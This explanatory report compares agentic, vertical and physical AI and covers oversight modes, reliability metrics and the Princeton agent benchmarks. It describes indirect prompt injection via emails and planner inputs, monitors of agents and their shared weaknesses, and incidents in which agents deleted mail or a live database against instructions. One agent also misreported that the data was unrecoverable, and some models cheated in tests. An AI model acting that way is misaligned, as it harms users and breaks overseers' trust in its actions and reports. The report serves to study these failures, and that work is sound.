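# Agentic, vertical and physical AI: how their safety and oversight needs differ

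## What are agentic, vertical and physical AI?

Agentic AI, vertical AI and physical AI are names the technology industry uses to sell artificial intelligence. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf with little step-by-step instruction. Vertical AI is built or adapted for one field of work, such as radiology or driving, or approved by a regulator for that field. Physical AI senses and acts in the material world through a machine, such as a robot or a vehicle. The names spread between 2024 and 2026, mainly through companies, investors and trade shows. They are trade terms rather than research categories, and all three can apply to a single product.

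A common example of agentic AI is an assistant that manages an email inbox for a day. In the morning, its user might tell it to deal with routine messages and keep the afternoon free. The assistant then reads the mail as it arrives, answers some of it, files the rest and moves a meeting, and the user may not look at any of this until the evening. A chatbot would only draft a reply for the user to send.

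A model that reads medical scans is an example of vertical AI because it does part of one profession's work. A hospital gives it a chest scan, the model marks a region that may be a tumour, and a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) looks at the mark and writes the report. Such a model may never act on anything itself.

An example of physical AI is a robot that carries goods through a warehouse or tidies a home. A model takes input from cameras and other sensors, and its output drives the robot's motors. Because people share the space with the robot, its errors can injure them. Jyoti Shah of the data-processing company ADP said that "hallucination in motion can be disastrous" at a panel that Scientific American covered in *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026). Hallucination means false output that a model presents as fact.

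### Where the names come from

The three terms appeared together in January 2026 at CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. *CES 2026* (2026), the closing press release from the Consumer Technology Association, the trade body that owns the show, listed the areas where AI was advancing: digital twins, agentic AI, vertical AI, industrial AI and "physical AI in robotics". A digital twin is a virtual model of a real machine or factory. Data Phoenix's *The CES 2026 Trends to Watch session previews the three megatrends* (2026) describes industrial AI as AI embedded in manufacturing and logistics.

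The list follows no single principle. Industrial AI looks very much like vertical AI for factories, and a digital twin is a simulation technique that any of the others might use. The association also applied the names inconsistently. Its release put driverless taxis under "mobility", but Brian Comiskey, its in-house futurist, counted autonomous vehicles as physical AI in his opening talk that week, according to GamesBeat's *CES 2026* (2026). Comiskey also gave the inbox example, telling the press that AI had moved from helping someone write an email to helping them manage an inbox for an entire day.

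Of the three terms, "vertical" came into business use first. A vertical is a market made up of one industry, while a horizontal product sells to all industries. Investors already used the word for subscription software sold to a single industry; Greylock's *Vertical AI*, an essay from a venture capital firm, names Toast and Procore, which serve restaurants and builders, as forerunners. Watkins (2017), in *AI and Machine Learning*, a post for the venture firm Mercury Fund, applied the distinction to AI. He expected a few very large winners among horizontal tools and many more openings in industries such as medicine, manufacturing, and oil and gas. By June 2024, vertical AI had its own chapter in Bessemer Venture Partners' *State of the Cloud 2024* (2024), which predicted that vertical AI companies would be worth at least ten times as much as the older one-industry software firms. These writers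 invest in such companies, and the term is useful to them because it identifies the customer, but it doesn't describe how a product works or fails.

The term "physical AI" came from academic research, and industry now uses it differently. According to Brogan's Imperial College London news item, *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*, the roboticists Aslan Miriyev and Mirko Kovač were the first to define it, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020. They used it to mean making physical systems that can do what living organisms do, and they wanted universities to teach materials science, mechanical engineering, computer science, biology and chemistry together for this purpose. Kovač complained that robot "bodies" had fallen well behind robot "brains".

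Nvidia, which makes chips for training and running AI, gave the term almost the opposite emphasis, placing the novelty in the model that runs the machine. "The next wave of AI is physical AI," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taipei in June 2024, as Caulfield reported in *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX* on the company's blog. Nvidia's definition, which Quartz quoted, was "models that can understand instructions and autonomously perform complex tasks" in the real world. The company sells the chips and simulation software that robot makers use to train such models. Usage at CES in 2026 was closer to Nvidia's than to Miriyev and Kovač's.

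Of the three terms, "agentic" has the most complicated history. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces its wide academic use to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who in 1986 applied it to people's capacity to act intentionally and control their own lives. Computer scientists used the noun "agent" without the adjective. By the mid-1990s, they meant a system that sits in an environment, senses it and acts on it without direct supervision to meet its design goals, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor who has studied agents for three decades, told the Associated Press that researchers at the time found no perfect dividing line between software that was an agent and software that was not (*Beyond chatbots to agent AI workers*, Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

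Two papers of 2023 brought "agentic" into the discussion of AI risk. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that raise a system's agency:

- The system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- It behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve some quantifiable objective.
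- Its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

Their example was a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers and compile the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Later that year, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They defined "agenticness" as a matter of degree: a system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, do so in more complicated settings, cope better with the unexpected and work with less human supervision. They called agenticness "a property rather than a category" and saw no clear line between agents and the AI systems of the day.

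Marketers then turned "agentic" into a product category. Digiday credited the AI researcher Andrew Ng with coining "agentic AI" in June 2024, but the 2023 papers had already used the term. Ng did help to popularise the adjective. In late 2025 the Associated Press wrote that what makes a product agentic "depends on who's selling it". In the same report, Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, objected that companies applied the word to "any action a computer might do", including web searches.

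Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), a review article, reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents collaborate, with persistent memory and a changing division of tasks. Botti regards the phrase as mostly a buzzword for what his field has studied for decades. For questions of safety, a fairly narrow definition is the useful one. An agent is an AI system with tools, such as email access or the ability to run code, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agentic AI is the use of such a system to carry out multi-step tasks for a person.

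### How many are in use

These terms are loosely defined, which makes the systems they cover hard to count, and only physical AI has anything close to an official statistic. Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Shipments of professional service robots, which work outside factory production, rose by 24% to almost 250,000. Transport and logistics robots, the class closest to the warehouse robot, accounted for 117,000 of them.

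The factory figure greatly overstates the amount of physical AI. The federation uses the definition of an industrial robot from ISO, the international standards body. That definition, given in the federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, is essentially a reprogrammable manipulator under automatic control. An arm that repeats one programmed weld all day meets this definition even if it has no AI.

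The nearest equivalent for agentic AI is a catalogue, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 highly agentic and widely used products but does not count their users. Nobody appears to count vertical AI across fields. The Consumer Technology Association's figure that 63% of US workers have used AI at work covers all types of AI, so it does not show how widely any of these three is used.

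### Models, products and tool calls

Many of these products use a foundation model, a large model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains on a broad range of data and that other companies then build on. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each product adds its own standing instructions, customer data, user interface, connections to other software, and limits on what the system may do, so two products can share one model and behave quite differently.

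An AI system's developer builds it, and its deployer puts it to use. With a scan reader, the developer is usually a software company and the deployer a hospital. When a company builds a system on another firm's foundation model, both firms do part of the building. In Shavit and colleagues' example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, and ran the infrastructure. Another company built an app on top, with its own instructions, interface and invitation template, and a customer told the app which meetings to arrange. (Shavit and colleagues call the company that builds and operates the app a "system deployer", so their term covers some of what "developer" covers here.) If the assistant books the wrong meeting, the fault may lie in the model, the app or the customer's request.

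A language model on its own only produces output for someone to read, so it needs tool calls to act. The developer gives the model a description of the operations it may request, such as searching a mailbox, opening a message or sending a reply. When the model outputs a request in the right format, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then makes its next request, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or some limit stops it. Much of the practical control over an agent happens between the request and its execution, when ordinary software can refuse the request, wait for a person's consent or log it.

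### Reliability, oversight and responsibility

Average accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. Reliability, by contrast, is the degree to which a system behaves the same way each time, withstands small changes, signals when it may fail and keeps its failures small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes these components from engineering in safety-critical fields such as nuclear power.

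Suppose that two models each read 100 scans and get 95 right. One errs on the same five blurred images in every run and gives them low confidence scores, so a radiologist can catch every mistake by rereading the low-scoring scans. The other errs on a different five in each run and scores them all as certain, so a radiologist would have to reread all 100. A hospital should not treat the two models as equals, even though their accuracy is identical. Averages also hide how serious the errors are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures in agentic systems are benign but some are catastrophic. An average error rate counts one error whether an inbox agent misfiles a newsletter or sends a confidential contract to a competitor.

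How much this matters depends on when a person reviews the system's actions. Under approval before action, a person must agree to each step, or each risky step, before it happens. For example, the inbox agent drafts a payment but doesn't send it until a person approves. Shavit and colleagues recommend this for decisions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. They add that the person needs enough context to understand the consequences of approving.

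Under monitoring with power to interrupt, the system acts unless someone stops it, as when a warehouse supervisor keeps a stop button in reach while watching a robot. The person no longer holds up the work, but has to notice trouble in time. Since people cannot read an agent's logs as fast as it produces them, Shavit and colleagues suggest using another AI system to check the agent's reasoning and actions. They warn that an input that makes the agent malfunction may do the same to its monitor. They also propose a cruder safeguard, a timer that periodically halts the agent until a person reauthorises it.

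In review after the fact, people examine records, samples or incidents once the actions are done. A radiology department might recheck a sample of last month's scans, and the owner of the inbox might read a log of everything the agent sent. This takes the least time and can cover the widest range of actions. It cannot prevent the harm under review, so Shavit and colleagues would confine it to actions that are easier to reverse. A deployer can combine these arrangements in one product, for example by asking for consent to payments but only logging what the agent archives.

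Oversight does not determine who is accountable or liable when an error goes uncaught. Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome, and liability means being legally required to pay for it. These can fall on different parties. After a missed tumour, for example, the radiologist who signed the report may have to account for it to the patient and a professional board, while the hospital's insurer pays. Calling the system an agent changes neither accountability nor liability. Chan and colleagues stress that attributing agency to software does not shift moral responsibility from people onto it, and they compare this to the position of employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

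Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that it can still be unclear who is responsible for harm an agent causes. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company behind the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have required a human buyer. Each can arguably blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but they don't firmly recommend which one.

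## Are these three kinds of system, or three properties that one system can have?

Agentic, vertical and physical are better understood as three properties that one system can have. "Agentic" describes how much a system does unprompted, "vertical" how narrow its field is, and "physical" whether it moves physical objects. A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) has all three properties, because it chooses its own manoeuvres, does a single kind of work and moves a car through traffic. Counting systems with none of the properties, there are eight possible combinations.

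| Acts with little prompting? | Keeps to one field? | Moves matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | General chatbot |
| Yes | No | No | Inbox agent |
| No | Yes | No | Scan-reading tool |
| Yes | Yes | No | Prescription-renewal agent |
| No | Yes | Yes | Factory arm with vision, running a fixed programme |
| No | No | Yes | Remotely piloted general-purpose robot |
| Yes | No | Yes | Household humanoid acting alone |
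| Yes | Yes | Yes | Robotaxi |

The yes-or-no answers simplify matters of degree. *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a welding arm on a set path can correct its own position very precisely and still have little autonomy, because engineers have fixed the task and the sequence beforehand. A person at the controls makes the remotely piloted robot's decisions. If software replaces the pilot, the same robot moves down a row.

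The prescription agent shows a similar shift. Doctronic, a chatbot, began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026 under a state pilot programme. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors reviewed every order in the programme's first phase and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctronic fully fits the agentic row only once doctors stop reviewing its orders, which could happen without any change to the software.

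In practice the properties tend to go together. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2026) reviews 93 systems for remote patient care, so the field is roughly constant. It grades each system by how far it goes from information towards action. Systems in the lower grades collect data, raise alerts or make recommendations, and people decide what to do. Those in the upper grades prepare or trigger an action under human supervision, or act without immediate confirmation. Nine of the 16 systems with a robot body (56%) reached the upper grades, compared with 13 of the 77 without one (17%). A system can still be physical without being agentic, or the reverse, since seven robots left decisions to people and 13 systems in the upper grades had no body. The review included only robots that were part of a larger monitoring system, so the percentages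 don't describe care robots in general. Only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained use, and all four were in the lower grades.

### What each property adds to oversight

An agentic system makes more decisions that nobody reviews. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a system gains autonomy only if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. An inbox agent that sends forty messages a day makes forty decisions its user may never review.

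But a tool doesn't have to act by itself to have this effect. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes credit-scoring software that lenders had classed as decision support. In practice, it came to make the decisions because reviewers increasingly deferred to its output. Formally, a person approved every loan, so counting the steps the software took unprompted would not have revealed the problem.

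Being vertical usually makes a system easier to oversee. A narrow field often has known right answers to test against, licensed professionals who can judge the output, and an existing regulator. In scan reading, for example, a biopsy can later show whether a region the AI marked was a tumour, a radiologist signs the report, and regulators already approve medical devices.

The Utah programme shows that a narrow medical product can lack much of this. Perrone's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state officials waived the laws that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to step in. The five members of the board overseeing the programme were all AI specialists, and none was a doctor. Perrone also reported that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned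 of the launch from the news, and that 11 members of the licensing board wrote to the state in March asking it to halt the programme.

A system's narrow scope also protects people only as long as someone enforces it. If a developer tests a tumour detector only on adults, it will still score a child's scan, and nothing in the score will show that the test results don't apply. A general model, by contrast, takes on a specific field's risks when people deploy it in that field. Engin and Hand note that the same language model can summarise articles and support clinical decisions without any change.

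Software can also leave little time to intervene and no way to undo a mistake, two problems often attributed to physical action. *Physical AI* contrasts a simulated run, which can restart from a saved state, with a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample, which may be impossible to restore. But *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, lists writes, deployments and payments as high-risk operations that can be irreversible. An agent's deletion of the only copy of a firm's customer records is harder to reverse than a warehouse robot's leaving a crate on the wrong shelf. Engin and Hand cite high-frequency trading as a case where software makes decisions too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully.

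There are two real differences, I would argue on this evidence, and neither is speed.

Physical actions can injure people directly. A company can make many software actions reversible by keeping backups or delaying payments, but it cannot undo an injury. A physical command is also less certain to have its intended result. Software can usually confirm that a file has been deleted, whereas a robot may complete its grasping motion while the glass is still on the table. Physical agents also keep the weaknesses of digital ones. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes them as bringing the existing problems of reasoning, alignment, robustness and security into settings where mistakes have physical consequences.

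### How governance researchers divide up the same systems

Classifications made for governance also describe systems by their properties, though not quite these three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how far the system must break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They call the four grades together an agentic profile.

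| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy corresponds roughly to "agentic", and low generality to "vertical". None of the trade names corresponds to goal complexity, but it matters for oversight. A person can check a summary against the original document, but will struggle to judge a long plan that trades several aims against one another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a system's profile changes when a developer adds tools or a deployer changes the setting. The two language models in the table are long out of date, but their grades still illustrate how tools change a profile.

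The efficacy scale is hard to apply to software agents. It sorts environments into simulated, physical and "mediated" ones. In a mediated environment, a system affects the outside world only through people. An agent that makes a payment or wipes a server needs no person in between and handles no physical object, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the three classes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude with tools mainly in the mediated class, but acknowledge that it can act more directly through software.

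*Physical AI* avoids this difficulty by classifying agents according to what their actions change directly. Digital agents change information and physical agents change physical states, so a payment is digital whatever it leads to later. The paper treats autonomy separately, as a continuum from fixed automation to the pursuit of goals. A physical agent doesn't need a robot body. For example, a traffic-management system qualifies if it changes signal timings and adjusts them according to the resulting flow. This division is cleaner, but it doesn't account for how narrow a system's field is or how much damage an action can do.

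Damage is the main concern of Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which offers organisations a way to rate the agents they build. ARC separates agents along four axes:

- primary function and task domain
- degree of autonomy and human involvement
- operating environment
- authority to act and reach into other systems

Liu and colleagues derive seven types of agent from these axes, including coding assistants, decision-support systems, transaction agents and "embedded/physical" agents. The types overlap, since a robotaxi is also autonomous and a purchasing agent also uses tools. The risk rating is based mostly on the user's scores, from 1 to 3, on twelve dimensions such as reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious risk.

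In the worked examples, physical agents average 1.92 and decision-support tools only 1.42, but both land in the top tier. The decision-support tools get there because some of them handle regulated data. A deployer can tell from the tier that a system needs care, but not which risks it poses. Those risks need different safeguards, since an emergency stop does not help when patient records leak.

Liu and colleagues score transaction agents 1 on authority to act, which looks wrong. They define these agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, and ARC's scale gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would have moved the agents from the middle tier to the top. The examples are only illustrative, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same system differently. They also advise users to assess the specific system instead of inferring its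 risk from its type, which seems right given the apparent error in their own example.

### The case against fixed categories

Engin and Hand object to any scheme that classifies a system only once. Retraining can change what a system does, and people can change how much they rely on it, as with the credit-scoring software, without anyone reclassifying it. They propose tracking three dimensions over time: who actually makes the decisions, how far the system runs without intervention, and how responsibility is divided. A hospital could, for example, measure how often clinicians override a diagnostic tool. If they almost never do, the tool has gained authority that its "advisory" label doesn't reflect.

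One objection is that many institutions cannot work with a position on a graph that keeps moving. A regulator has to tell a company before launch whether its product needs approval. An insurer has to decide which risks a policy covers, and a standards body has to define which machines a test applies to. Engin and Hand concede most of this. They want to keep categories as "regulatory anchors" and warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty and confusion. They compare their approach to body mass index, a continuous measure on which doctors set cut-offs for "overweight" and "obese".

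So the dispute is mainly about when to reclassify a system. The Utah programme suggests that tying a new assessment to a definite event, such as the end of doctors' review, could work. Gradual drift is harder to catch. A falling override rate may mean that clinicians have stopped checking or that the tool has improved, so someone would have to recheck a sample of cases independently to tell which.

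### When a language model plans a robot's actions

The choice between kinds and properties has practical consequences for mixed systems. Suppose a nurse in a care home asks a humanoid robot to take a resident his evening tablets. A language model breaks the request into steps, such as opening the cabinet, picking up the right box and walking to the room, and separate controllers turn each step into movement. Xu recommends this kind of split because specialised controllers can meet timing and safety limits that a language model cannot.

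Permissions carry over to robots better than the other safeguards for software agents. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that rules about who may authorise what apply to robots without modification. He has not yet tested his framework, but the claim is plausible for permissions, since a rule that only a nurse may unlock the medicine cabinet works much as it would for a confidential file. Approval before action also works for whole steps, but it cannot work for the movements within them. *Physical AI* describes Helix 02, a humanoid control system from the company Figure, in which one layer sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, so a five-second reach involves a thousand targets.

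Other software safeguards are also weaker when the system controls a robot. A log of commands can show that the robot was told to hand over the tablets, but only sensors or a person can confirm that the resident has them. Restoring an earlier state is impossible once he has swallowed the wrong tablets. Halting the planner with a timer, as Shavit and colleagues suggest for software agents, does not solve the separate problem of stopping the robot safely, because it may leave the robot in mid-stride with a load in its hands.

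The medical field's safeguards cover the medicine and little else. The robot's software can check the box against the resident's prescription, because a right answer exists, and a nurse can confirm the dose. Neither check covers how hard the robot grips a frail person's hand, and a nursing licence does not qualify someone to judge a walking controller. If the planner also accepts requests to cook or move furniture, evidence from medicine deliveries does not apply to those tasks. The care home would have to restrict the robot to a list of tasks to keep the benefit of a narrow field.

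Limits on a robot's speed and force apply whatever its language model plans, provided that they run separately from the model. They do not check whether an action is the right one, so a robot can hand over the wrong tablets and stay within every limit. The factory practice of checking the whole programme in advance does not carry over to robots that a language model controls. Engineers can test every movement of an arm on a fixed path, but a language model can combine familiar steps in an order that nobody has tested.

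Faults can also pass from one part of such a system to another. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, traces how digital failures and attacks in data and decision-making lead to physical harm. In the care home, someone might hide an instruction in a text that the planner reads, telling it to bring a different drug. The force limits would not detect this, and a prescription check would detect it only by reading the medical record directly instead of relying on the planner's account of it.

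## How often do agents that manage everyday tasks fail?

Agents that manage everyday tasks have no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the model, the length of the task and what counts as failure. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. In its tests, one leading model cheated in 0.8% of runs, and another, released within the same week, cheated in 18.6%. Researchers have measured how agents behave on fixed sets of tasks, so neither figure is the chance that an inbox agent will mishandle a given email. The results are easier to interpret once you know where in its work an agent can go wrong.

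### Where errors enter

An agent works in a cycle: it reads the request, plans, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats.

An agent can make its first error when it interprets the request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University give the example of an AI travel agent that correctly books a flight when a user asks for "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when the user's colleague asks for "Friday AM".

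An agent can also lose an instruction that it read correctly. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the surrounding software often replaces older text with a summary, which may leave something out. This step is called compaction. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case on X in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting her mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

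Yue's rule existed only as text for the model to read. If the mail software had blocked every deletion she hadn't approved, the rule would still have been enforced after compaction, regardless of what the model lost.

The tools an agent uses can also fail. A search service may time out, and a poorly built agent may then report that there were no results, or invent some. A database may return dates in a new format after an update. A better-built agent tries again, looks for another source, or tells the user what it could not find.

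The last kind of error requires an attacker. An inbox agent reads email from strangers, and the model receives that email as text, just as it receives its user's requests. If an email tells the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, the model may treat this as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the chat. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data this way without the user doing anything.

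### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

This calculation is usually too pessimistic because it assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Agents see the results of their actions and can often correct their mistakes. If the agent in the example notices and fixes four out of five errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing without one rises from 37% to about 82%.

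Agents can't recover from every mistake, though. An agent can rerun a failed search, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read. It may also fail to notice an early mistake. If it misreads the date of a meeting at step 5, every later step may be consistent with the wrong date, and nothing in the results will look like an error. So two agents with the same error rate per step can differ greatly in how often they finish the job.

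### The same task, more than once

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report the share of tasks that an agent completes, often from a single run. Someone who relies on an agent every day also needs to know whether it will keep succeeding at the same task. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task, averaged over tasks. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark τ-bench. If each run at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k.

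Two agents can have the same 90% average success rate but fail in different ways. One might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Average success | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Always right on 90% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

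Rabanser and colleagues define their own measure, outcome consistency, as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

The second agent is easier to oversee because it fails consistently, like the scan reader that always errs on the same images. But if a consistent agent misapplies a refund rule, it will do so for every customer, so its owner benefits from the consistency only after finding the fault.

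A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It reverses the ranking, because over eight runs the first agent scores almost 1 and the second stays at 0.90. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works, but an inbox agent gets only one chance to send each reply.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

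| Dimension | Metric | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
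| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool names ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with rephrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful task has a higher confidence score than a failed one |
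| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that have one |

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for all of predictability. Safety has its own score:

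safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. They want any fall in the safety metrics to count as a breach of a separate, hard limit.

The paper's safety score can still hide the difference between rare, severe failures and more frequent, minor ones. It weights severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with a high-severity failure in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity failure in 4% of tasks. Anyone choosing between the two would need to see compliance and severity separately.

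The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The team used its airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Accuracy rose markedly without the faulty tasks, so errors in the benchmark had caused some of the failures in older results.

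Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules. With only five runs, the consistency formula overstates how consistent erratic agents are. The first agent in the example above has a true score of 0.64 but would score about 0.71 on average.

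Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks give an agent fewer ways to go wrong, though the difficulty of the benchmarks or the way they ran them may also matter. Sorting a whole inbox is probably more like GAIA than the airline tasks, because the mail can be about anything.

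The agents were weakest on consistency. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach an answer.

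Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently. This is odd, because a server error is a real obstacle, unlike a paraphrase. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different web search and change the results of every later step.

Results on predictability were mixed. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, so their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates the tasks a model gets right from those it gets wrong, improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Even on τ-bench it improved from a low base, and for most models, setting aside the low-confidence tasks worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. This matters for anyone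 who hopes to review only the cases an agent flags as doubtful, because a model may accurately estimate that it gets about 80% of tasks right without being able to identify the other 20%.

The safety results were the most encouraging. On the airline tasks, which the team analysed in detail, recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

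These results call for caution because two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, the team ran each benchmark with only one software framework around the models, and GPT-4o can misjudge a violation. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse the main result, which held for all three companies.

### A deleted database

Rabanser and colleagues apply their metrics to a real failure. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to make any changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself. Replit later separated its agents' development databases from those that hold live data.

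The Princeton team believes that testing could have revealed the weakness before release, either by measuring the severity of errors or by checking whether the agent still obeys a ban on deletion when someone rewords it. Such tests might have caught it, but they can easily miss rare failures. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, make 130 runs, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has about an 88% chance of not appearing in any of them. With thousands of customers using the agent daily, the same failure would appear within hours. Replit's separation of the databases works however rare the error is, because it keeps the agent from reaching the data it might delete.

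### What newer models have changed

The newest models in the Princeton tests were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Patience (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, set new highs in computer use, which means operating software through a screen as a person would. Patience also notes that the document OpenAI published with the model records a real decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning for signs of misalignment.

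Some gains in reliability follow mathematically from higher accuracy. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a 92% chance of completing a task eight times in a row (pass^8), against 43% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but they expect this to matter little in practice because people keep giving better agents harder work. That seems right for inbox agents too. As they improve, their owners will presumably hand over payments and negotiations as well as newsletters.

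### Agents that cheat

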